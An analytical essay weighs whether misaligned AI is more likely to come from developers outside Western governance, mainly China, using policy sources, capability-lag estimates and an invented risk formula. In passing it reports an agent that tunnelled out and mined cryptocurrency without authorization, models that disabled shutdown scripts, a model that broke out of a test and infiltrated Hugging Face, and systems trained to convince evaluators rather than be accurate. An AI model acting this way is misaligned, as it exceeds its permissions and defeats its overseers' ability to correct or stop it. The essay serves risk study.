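# Misalignment risk from AI developed outside Western governance, compared with the risk from Western labs

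## What counts as misalignment and as development outside Western governance

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned when it pursues aims or takes actions that its developers did not intend and would reject. The problem has become more pressing because companies now sell AI agents that run code, use websites and carry out multi-step tasks, so a system with an unintended aim can act on it. In the gravest scenarios, the system permanently escapes human control. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, reports that some experts consider even human extinction plausible, while others expect that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time or that AI will never become capable enough to escape control.

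A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Some people argue that a misaligned system is more likely to come from a developer outside Western rules and oversight, especially a Chinese one, than from a lab in the United States or Europe. The argument is intuitive, but it tends to mix several different worries, and nobody can test it without first defining "misaligned" and deciding which developers count as outside Western governance.

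### Misalignment, loss of control and misuse

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a small case of misalignment in ROME, an agent trained on Alibaba's cloud. The cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The training team suspected a configuration error or a break-in, but the firewall's timestamps matched moments in the training logs when the agent was running code. The agent had opened a remote-access tunnel to an outside address and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency without authorization. Neither action was requested in a prompt or needed for the assigned tasks.

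The agent probably had nothing like a wish for money. *Let It Flow* attributes the behaviour to a side effect of free tool use during training, so some definitions might exclude it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) reserve "misalignment" for a system that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent (on a generous reading of "knowingly"). If the system does not recognise the harm, they class it as a mistake. They separate the two because ordinary testing works well against mistakes, whereas a misaligned system may give its overseers confident answers that it knows to be wrong. A definition that covers actions as well as aims includes ROME and does not require deciding what an agent knew.

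Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, contain or shut down a system whose actions they reject. A box in *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, collects industry reports of models that, when ordered to stop, rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. This points toward loss of control, but a model that disables one script has not escaped as long as its operators can still cut the power. They could not do that to an agent with copies running on machines that nobody has located.

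Misalignment can occur without loss of control. ROME's developers noticed the problem because of a firewall alert, and they could still intervene. Control can also be lost without misalignment. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone might deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free of it.

Misuse is harm done by a person who directs an AI system to do it, as when a criminal asks a model for help breaking into a hospital's network and the model complies. Developers try to prevent misuse with safeguards, such as training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Weak safeguards are dangerous, but they are mainly evidence about misuse, because a model that will help anyone with anything may have no unintended aims. Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse from misalignment by whether the user or the AI has the bad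 intent. They concede that some real cases will involve both, since a misaligned system could recruit a criminal to smuggle its trained parameters out of the company.

### Why training can instil aims that nobody chose

Developers build a modern AI model as a network with a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. An algorithm tunes these values on examples, so developers do not write the model's behaviour line by line. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound; a language model typically learns to predict the next fragment of text. This produces a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialised for any particular task. During later reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a human rater or an automatic checker scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour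 more common.

No one installs an aim directly at any point in that process. The developer supplies scores and hopes they reinforce the behaviour it wants. The score can be a poor stand-in for the goal. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from a sound score. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

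Labs in Hangzhou, Paris and San Francisco all train models in broadly this way, and the training can fail in the same way at each. If location affects the risk, it does so through the practices around training, such as how hard a company looks for unintended behaviour and how much delay it will accept to fix what it finds.

Models also cross borders. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Distillation is the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, which may come from a different company or country. The new model imitates the original at much lower cost. Chips move less freely because US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI processors to China, which limits the computing power available to developers there. TC260 lists export controls among the risks to AI safety because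 they threaten the supply of chips, software and tools.

### Censorship, and whose values an obedient AI would serve

Public debate about Chinese AI often confuses censorship with misalignment. If a developer trains a Chinese chatbot not to discuss the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, and the chatbot declines to discuss it, the chatbot is doing what its developer intended. It is therefore aligned in the sense that matters for loss of control. If it answered freely despite that training, it would be misaligned, even if people welcomed the answer. One can still object strongly to the censorship on other grounds.

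Part of the confusion comes from the word "misalignment". Bengio and colleagues use a definition under which a system can be misaligned with its developers, its users, a specific community or society as a whole, depending on the context. On the widest reading, a censored model is misaligned with everyone who wants an honest answer. That usage is legitimate, but it makes nearly every system misaligned with somebody and doesn't help judge which systems might resist shutdown.

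Chinese policy also treats political speech and misalignment differently. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that control over politically sensitive content had been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, while loss of human control appeared in a non-binding framework, the predecessor of TC260's current one. So China's strict rules on speech are poor evidence of whether it is strict or lax on misalignment. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American research institute MIRI, quotes President Xi Jinping calling in July 2026 for measures "to forestall loss of control".

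The fear that a powerful AI would faithfully serve the Chinese government is a fear of alignment succeeding. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that both misaligned and aligned general AI could bring catastrophe, with aligned AI doing so through the people who command it, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Shah and colleagues define misuse as going against the developer's intent, which leaves out harm that a state-backed developer might itself order. It is simpler to count any harm that a person directs as misuse, whoever the person is. The fear of an obedient Chinese AI also conflicts with the fear of a misaligned one, because the less able its developers are to make a system obey, the less useful it is to the government.

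### What Western governance consists of

Western governance of AI is a loose mix of laws, government evaluators, voluntary company plans, courts and press. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to mitigate the risks those models pose, and that a voluntary Code of Practice offers guidance on how to comply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the European Commission's enforcement powers begin in August 2026. In the United States, the states have acted first. California's SB 53 requires certain frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to a state office, and gives certain employees whistleblower protection, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state laws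 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed and that the modest ones that passed mirror what industry already did.

Government AI safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models and study their risks. Companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out what they will test, the thresholds at which they will act, and how they will act. Courts can hear claims against a developer, and reporters can publish what its employees tell them. Securities law also requires companies to disclose some information. According to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026), when SpaceX, the parent of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, filed to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that xAI faced regulatory risk from AI laws in the EU, California and New York.

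Several of these parts exist elsewhere. China has binding AI rules, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on the Singapore AI Safety Institute's site, includes loss-of-control risk assessment. Countries can still differ in which parts they combine and in how far courts and the press act independently of the government.

A developer's main legal home is a workable test of whether it counts as Western. Western developers are those based in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Australia or New Zealand. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (with its London-based lab DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral. The leading non-Western developers are Chinese and include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Tencent and ByteDance. South Korea's Naver and LG also count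 as non-Western, as does G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Because the test uses legal jurisdiction rather than alliances or form of government, it groups democratic South Korea with China.

### Cases that strain the boundary

xAI is based in the West, but its own safety plan has constrained it only lightly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an American organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes the plan as describing thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". METR found that the plan set conditions for halting a model's deployment but not its development. The law still applies to xAI. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) claims compliance with the California act, and the 2026 successor, also titled *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, follows the safety chapter of the EU code in its treatment of risk.

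Mistral is subject to the EU's AI Act, but it was not on METR's list of twelve companies with published policies, which was current to December 2025. Mistral and xAI, like DeepSeek, received failing safety grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Being based in the West is therefore a much better guide to what governments can require of a company than to what the company does voluntarily.

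Naver and G42 complicate the boundary from the non-Western side, since both were on METR's list. Naver, a South Korean internet company, names loss of control as one of the two threats its framework covers, while METR's comparison shows Meta's policy covering only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. G42's policy covers biological threats and offensive hacking, and treats both as human misuse of its models, so it has little bearing on misalignment. METR did find that it sets conditions for halting development, which goes further than xAI's policy. Siméon Campos, the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, says in *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos 2025) that his group co-wrote G42's policy. Expertise in safety policy can thus easily reach developers even where Western law can't be enforced against them.

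The hardest case to classify is a Chinese open-weight model used by an American company. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and infiltrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face then investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model, because commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hugging Face only ran the model, but an American firm could also train such a model further and connect it to its customers' accounts. It would be odd to call the result simply Chinese or American.

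Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: a system capable enough to undermine control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. These conditions help to divide the responsibility. The Chinese developer supplied most of the capability and the original propensities, meaning how likely the model is to deceive, resist correction or exceed its instructions. The American firm may have improved or worsened those propensities, and it alone decided what the model could access and what it was permitted to do. Western law can be applied to the firm wherever the model was built. A fair comparison should therefore attribute the model's initial training to China and its alteration and deployment to the United States. Such arrangements may be common, given the demand for Chinese models. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models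 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight in August 2026.

### What "more probable" can mean

Someone who calls a misalignment catastrophe "more probable" outside the West may mean per-system risk, which is the probability that a system able to escape control would do so and that nobody would stop it, given who built it. This comparison assumes that both groups have already built such a system, and it depends on how well each group trains, tests and monitors what it builds.

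The claim can also be about each group's share of the risk, the part of the total probability of catastrophe that comes from its developers. That share depends on both the risk per system and how likely the group is to build a dangerous system. A reckless developer has a high risk per system, but its share stays small while it is years short of the necessary capability. Careful developers may have the larger share if they build most of the dangerous systems.

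Policymakers often need a different comparison, of how much a given measure can lower each group's risk. The US Congress can compel an American lab to accept inspection, but it can influence a Chinese lab only indirectly, for instance through chips, trade or a treaty. An American legislator could believe that a Chinese system would be riskier than an American one and still do more good by regulating at home. A single policy can also lower one measure of risk while raising another. Export controls might shrink China's share of the risk by delaying a dangerous system there, but raise the risk per system if developers short of computing power cut their safety testing first.

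## The argument for greater risk outside the West, and how to compare the two risks

### Where the argument comes from

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an early version of the argument in their 2023 Foreign Affairs essay *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*. They concede that an AI disaster could happen anywhere and that the United States runs a high risk of damaging failures because it pioneers new capabilities. They still judge the danger "most severe in China", citing a relaxed attitude to technological hazards, a state drive to overtake the United States, and a habit of mishandling crises.

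Drexel and Kelley's evidence on attitudes starts with an Ipsos survey published in 2022, in which only 35 percent of Americans thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with nearly four in five people in China. They explain the gap by what they call "disaster amnesia". In the United States, a serious accident fills the news, the public demands action and legislators tighten the rules. The Chinese government suppresses such news and falsifies death tolls, so the public can't press for change and business owners learn that carelessness has few consequences for them. Their examples include the poisoned infant formula of 2008 and the collision of high-speed trains near Wenzhou in 2011. Officials found scapegoats and announced reforms that, in Drexel and Kelley's view, did little to improve safety.

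The argument about crises is that officials who report bad news risk their careers, so they suppress it while the problem grows. China covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months; the virus infected more than 8,000 people worldwide and killed 774. The government then invested $850 million in public health systems meant to prevent a repeat. Yet after the first recorded COVID-19 case in Wuhan in December 2019, China did not acknowledge until January 20, 2020, that the virus might spread from person to person. By then, seven million people had travelled out of Wuhan.

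Drexel and Kelley add that a country trying to catch up often accepts more risk than the leader. They also anticipate the objection that China regulates AI and trails the United States. They answer that much Chinese AI law aims only to keep companies obedient and competitive, and that a trailing country can steal or copy an advanced model and strip out its safety features.

This evidence is uneven. The survey measured the mood of the general public, which is weak evidence about the engineers who train frontier models. The disaster record is a selection of China's worst failures and American cases of reform, so it can't show how often either country learns from accidents. It is most relevant to hidden failures, because a government that withheld news of an epidemic might also withhold news of an escaped AI system. Drexel and Kelley were also writing about AI dangers in general, rather than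 misalignment in particular. One of their examples is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms briefly wiped out a trillion dollars of share value. Another, which is a warning about misuse, is a group of drug researchers who used AI to devise 40,000 potential biochemical weapons in under six hours.

Drexel's later CNAS report with Caleb Withers, *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), gives much the same reasons for warning of the "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China". It defines a catastrophe as an event that demands the highest level of state response and that the state at first cannot manage. Its list of contributing problems includes misalignment and loss of control, but also operators who trust automation too much and AI trading systems that could set off a financial meltdown. One could therefore accept the report's conclusion and still doubt that misaligned AI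 in particular is more likely to come from China.

OscarD (2025) makes a version of the argument that is specifically about misalignment in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the consequences of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) coming to dominate AI. OscarD observes that most work on misalignment has come from the West and that far fewer people in China seem to understand the problem deeply. A Chinese lead would therefore probably mean "less effort from the leading AI project in preventing AI takeover". Because the United States is ahead now, any Chinese lead would also probably be narrow, and with both countries racing, neither would want to stop for safety work. The United States has a better chance of a lead large enough to allow time for safety work, though OscarD leaves open whether it would use the time that way.

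OscarD attributes part of the shortage of safety work to the West's general lead in AI research, and that part could fade as Chinese research grows. The point about time applies to any close race, since an American lab with a Chinese rival two months behind would face the same pressure. OscarD also sees one possible advantage in a Chinese lead, but expects its effect to be weak. The state would probably have centralised its developers by then, which could reduce racing among them.

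The same year, Tomás B. posted *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025) on LessWrong, another such forum. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all intellectual work at least as well as people, and USG is the US government. The question was about whose values such a system would serve, but several replies discussed safety. One commenter argued that Chinese censorship would make the world less likely to learn of warning shots, early failures that reveal a danger before it becomes catastrophic. The commenter also thought American voters, courts, journalists and nonprofits could restrain a reckless project better than anyone in China could.

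Another asked where to find the Chinese equivalents of METR, the British and American AI safety institutes, and the employees who left OpenAI in protest. Someone objected that top labs everywhere publish little, and someone else pointed to Concordia AI's 2024 report on Chinese safety research. In *What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a contributor who has taught at a Chinese university bets that people there are free to discuss extreme AI risks, because the list of censored topics is short and political.

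The argument has become prominent because people use it to justify building advanced AI quickly. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Max Tegmark, whose research group at MIT works on AI safety, describes a camp whose members consider superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) inevitable and conclude that their own company or country should build it first. "China" is one of their usual reasons. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites Drexel and Kelley's essay among the arms-race arguments that people use to justify abandoning established risk thresholds for critical technology. That seems harsh, because although Drexel and Kelley wanted tighter limits on the flow of AI research to China, they also urged American companies to strengthen their safety efforts and American diplomats to champion global standards.

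### The argument in five premises

Put together, the essays and forum posts amount to the following argument:

1. Developers outside the West can build a system able to escape human control, or soon will be able to.
2. Their laws do less than Western laws to prevent misalignment.
3. Their companies take less care: they test less, publish less and accept less delay for the sake of safety.
4. Their models are worse aligned.
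5. When one of their systems fails, companies or officials would hide the failure or let it run until nobody could stop it.

The conclusion is that a misalignment catastrophe is more likely to begin outside the West.

Some of these premises overlap. Weak laws and careless companies matter only because they produce worse-aligned models or make a bad model harder to stop. Someone who counts weak laws, careless companies and badly aligned models as three separate points against China may therefore be counting one fault three times. If Chinese models turned out to behave as well as American ones despite weaker rules, the weak rules would still matter, mainly as a warning about later models and a gap in oversight.

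The premises are also not enough to support the conclusion, which is about each group's share of the risk. All but the first concern the risk per system, so the argument still needs an estimate of how likely each group is to build such a system.

### What critics reply

*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, accepts that Chinese labs put less time and care into safety than the American AI community does, but finds no compelling evidence that this has made their models less safe in practice. It also argues that China is too far behind to win, citing private AI investment in 2025 of $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. If American labs build the most capable systems, they are also the most likely to build the first one that can escape control.

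Drexel and Kelley's point about copying is only a partial answer, because a copy arrives after the original. Copying adds much to China's share of the risk only if a later system can still cause a catastrophe after the first one exists. A large American lead would also weaken one common objection to safety rules. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the effect of such rules on the race is "too small to matter".

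A lead over China makes the West safer only if Western labs use it to work on safety, but they are also racing each other. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark criticises Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly and keep key resources such as chips from its adversaries. Tegmark thinks this would virtually guarantee that China races too and that both sides cut corners. He calls the contest a "suicide race". Unlike an arms race, it would leave everyone worse off, including the winner, if nobody could control the resulting AI.

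Tegmark's reply depends on his belief that companies will probably build AGI before anyone can control it. If careful labs could control it and careless ones could not, who won the race would matter a great deal. The 2026 LessWrong essay criticizes the race more narrowly. Its author suspects that Chinese labs stay near the frontier by distilling American models, and compares the American labs to a tow truck that speeds up to stop the car it is towing from catching up.

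Other critics dispute the claim that China would let a failure continue. They argue that a one-party state dislikes anything it cannot control, so it might stop a dangerous project sooner than an elected government would. The essay's author came to this view after hearing an interview with Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics. But a government has to learn that something is wrong before it can step in, and in Drexel and Kelley's examples, officials hid that kind of news.

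### A formula for comparing the risks

The premises and the replies are about different quantities, which a simple formula can combine. For each group of developers:

**risk = r × m × d**

Here r is the chance that the group builds a system able to escape control, m is the chance that such a system is dangerously misaligned, and d is the chance that nobody stops a misaligned one in time. The per-system risk is m × d. A group's share of the risk is its result divided by the total for both groups.

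Capability determines r. The quality of a company's training and testing affects m, while secrecy and slow officials raise d. Laws can affect both m and d by requiring developers to test their models and report what goes wrong. Modest differences can compound when multiplied, so a group that is 40 percent worse on both m and d has about twice the per-system risk.

All the numbers in the table are invented. In both cases, each non-Western system is twice as risky as each Western one, so the argument's claim about individual systems is true.

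| Invented case | Developers | r | Per-system risk (m × d) | Risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first system matters | Western | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.085 | 74% |
| Only the first system matters | Non-Western | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 26% |
| Every system matters | Western | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 39% |
| Every system matters | Non-Western | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 61% |

In the upper case, the first system able to escape control determines the outcome. If it escapes, later systems hardly matter, and if it stays under control, its owners use it to prevent later ones from doing harm. Only one group can be first, so the two values of r add up to 1, assuming somebody builds such a system. The West accounts for almost three quarters of the risk, even though its systems are half as dangerous, because it is much more likely to be first.

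In the lower case, a well-behaved American system gives no protection against a Chinese one built a year later. Both groups can build dangerous systems, so the two values of r need not add up to 1. China's lag then matters less, because a system that arrives second can still cause a catastrophe, and the non-Western group accounts for most of the risk. A commenter in the LessWrong thread thought the choice is usually between China reaching AGI 6–12 months after the United States and reaching it 3–6 months after, and rarely between AGI in America and AGI in China. On that view, the question is what a second system could still do after such a delay.

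The break-even condition shows how much more dangerous non-Western systems would have to be. Write p for per-system risk, W for Western developers and N for non-Western ones. The two groups carry equal risk when

r(N) × p(N) = r(W) × p(W)

Dividing both sides by r(N) × p(W) gives

**p(N) / p(W) = r(W) / r(N)**

Non-Western developers account for the larger share of the risk if their per-system risk, divided by the West's, exceeds the West's r divided by theirs. If only the first system matters, that threshold is 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7. With a Western per-system risk of 0.10, the non-Western risk would then have to exceed 0.57. If the Western risk were above about 0.18, non-Western developers could not account for the larger share even if every system they built escaped. If every system matters, the threshold is only 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3.

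The comparison also depends on who develops the first system. If non-Western systems are twice as risky as Western ones and only the first system matters, non-Western developers account for most of the risk once their chance of being first exceeds one in three.

The invented numbers can also be used to test the warning that China will build dangerous AI if America does not. If only the first system matters, the total risk is 11.5 percent. If every Western developer stopped and non-Western developers were certain to build the first system, the risk would rise to 20 percent, so the warning would be sound. If non-Western developers stopped instead, the risk would fall only to 10 percent, because the West would then be certain to build the first system. Halving the risk per Western system would lower the total more, to about 7 percent.

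When every system matters, the chance that at least one group causes a catastrophe is 1 − (0.91 × 0.86), or about 22 percent. Stopping only the Western labs would lower it to 14 percent, and stopping only the non-Western labs would lower it to 9 percent. These figures assume that each group could continue without the other, which is doubtful if Chinese labs rely on American models to keep up.

The formula also simplifies by counting only one system per group. Suppose Western companies run five such systems, each with a 10 percent risk of escaping, and non-Western companies run two, each with a 20 percent risk. If the systems fail independently, the chance that at least one escapes is about 41 percent for Western companies and 36 percent for non-Western companies. The West would have the higher overall risk, even though each of its systems is safer, because it runs more of them.

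*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Alexander on the blog Strange Loop Canon, lists further unknowns, including how fast AI would improve once it takes off, how much regulation slows developers and how hard alignment is. The difficulty of alignment is especially important here because the greater care that Western companies supposedly take makes a large difference to m only if alignment is neither easy nor nearly impossible with current methods. If it is easy, m is close to zero for careful and careless developers alike. If it is nearly impossible, m is close to one for both, and only r and the chance of stopping a system in time can make their risks differ.

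The formula also assumes that neither group's numbers depend on what the other group does. Racing makes that assumption false, because a company that fears a rival may shorten its tests to stay ahead. A higher r for one group can therefore raise m for the other.

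## Which developers could build a dangerous system first

Researchers compare developers by capability lag, the number of months one developer takes to match another's capabilities. They use this measure because no benchmark directly tests whether a developer could build a system able to escape human control. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. With that lag, a Chinese developer is unlikely to build the first dangerous system but could well build one within a year of the first.

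### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps of four to 14 months. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

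Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't publish the weights. In early 2026, the best open-weight models trailed by only four months on average. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so this figure partly measures China's lag, but it covers too short a period to show that the gap is closing permanently.

Hacking skill matters more here than average performance across all subjects, because an escaping system would probably have to get past its developer's security and then keep running on other people's machines. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the estimated gap was six to ten months.

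The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got similar results when it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cyber capability, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months.

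CAISI's scores, given here in percent, also suggest that familiar public tests can make the gap look too small.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
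| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All four models score near the maximum on the mathematics contest, so it can't be used to rank them. PortBench is harder, and CAISI keeps it private so that developers can't train on it. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own uncontaminated coding test.

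Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, briefly seemed to close the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by Arena, a service that ranks models by which answers people prefer. It also placed above Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking and cost 40 percent less.

A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a less impressive result from a joint British and American test. Evaluators gave the model a foothold in a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines and told it to attack. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts,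 while the best closed models had completed it in six and seven.

The evaluators also tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It never got as far as running code of its own choosing on the target, which the most capable models did for 20 of the flaws on average.

The later steps of the 32-step test require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed, so reaching step 17 does not mean that Kimi K3 is half as able as a perfect attacker. The simulated network was also an easy target, with no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alerts and a route that its builders had left open on purpose. Kimi K3 can therefore break into small, badly defended networks when told to, but that is only weak evidence about whether it could get out of a well-guarded data centre.

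Other measurements give the gap as a percentage. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a similar figure from Stanford University's AI Index: in March 2026, the top American model had 1,503 Arena points and the top Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 2.7 percent. Percentages of Arena points mean little, because the scale has no natural zero. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. The preference could be that slight even if China were many months behind on harder work.

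The latest estimates still show China behind the United States. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts the lag at six to seven months, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reported in late November that the lag might grow to nine months as Chinese labs contend with export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

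### Why Chinese developers trail

Most of the gap comes from Chinese labs' shortage of advanced chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting what the latter rent abroad. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI.

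China cannot yet make enough good chips for itself. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Yao Shunyu of Tencent, a former OpenAI researcher, said the main bottlenecks included lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, and the software that developers need to use the chips (translated in ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese hardware was improving on many measures but still faced major bottlenecks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimates that export controls make computing power about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies.

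Those companies also have much less to spend. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, whereas Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Z.ai's recent $5 billion fundraising would cover only about half of that. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and 80,000 Hours attributes this partly to the difficulty of making money from models that anyone can download for free. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can draw on profits from other businesses, but suppliers aren't allowed to ship them the best chips, so their money buys less computing power.

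Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, doubts that talent, electricity or data, three advantages people often credit to China, would let it overtake the United States soon.

Qian points out that some prominent AI researchers have returned to China, but most have not. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs pay. The chip shortage also makes recruitment harder, because researchers want computing power to test their ideas. 80,000 Hours describes China's position more favourably, saying that more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree there and a growing number are staying to work.

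China's largest apparent advantage is electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, though industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Cheap power helps developers run less efficient chips, but it can't replace chips they don't have. Qian considers the volume of advanced chips and memory to be the binding constraint. Memory matters because a processor sits idle when data reaches it too slowly.

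China's data advantage is weaker than it sounds. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content, and China's largest platforms keep outside companies from collecting their posts, so labs in both countries pre-train on much the same, mostly Western, internet. Pre-training is also becoming less important. Qian cites a projection that its share of computing at OpenAI and Anthropic would fall from 67 percent in early 2024 to 7 percent by late 2026, while the share of post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning, would rise from about 5 percent to 55 percent. Post-training needs specialised tasks and examples, and raw records of online activity are a poor substitute for them.

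More chips and memory could close much of Chinese labs' gap with American ones, while extra electricity or raw data would help little without them. More staff would help mainly once they had the hardware for experiments. Chinese engineering or a US government decision could change the supply of chips. Anthropic argues that stopping chip smuggling and illicit distillation might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and would benefit from both measures.

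### Why the measured lag may mislead

Most estimates date a model from its public release. American labs often keep their best models internal for months, while some evidence suggests that Chinese labs release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's analysis therefore adds about two months to the American lead. This adjustment is a guess, because outsiders can't see what either side has yet to release. Unreleased models also matter for safety, because a system could escape while its lab is still testing it.

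Chinese labs reached their present position partly by following American ones. Based on the past relation between computing power and capability, IFP estimates that a 16-fold computing advantage should give American labs a lead of about 13 months. It concludes from evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model that illicit distillation lets Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months. The remaining lead of about 6.5 months is close to the lag that Epoch AI measured.

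IFP's figures also give a rough idea of what more chips would achieve. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings. If every doubling is worth the same amount of time, then

**lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(ratio of computing power)**

Doubling China's computing power would therefore cut the underlying lead by only about three months. The rule is crude because it holds research ideas and staff constant, but it shows why buying chips closes the gap slowly.

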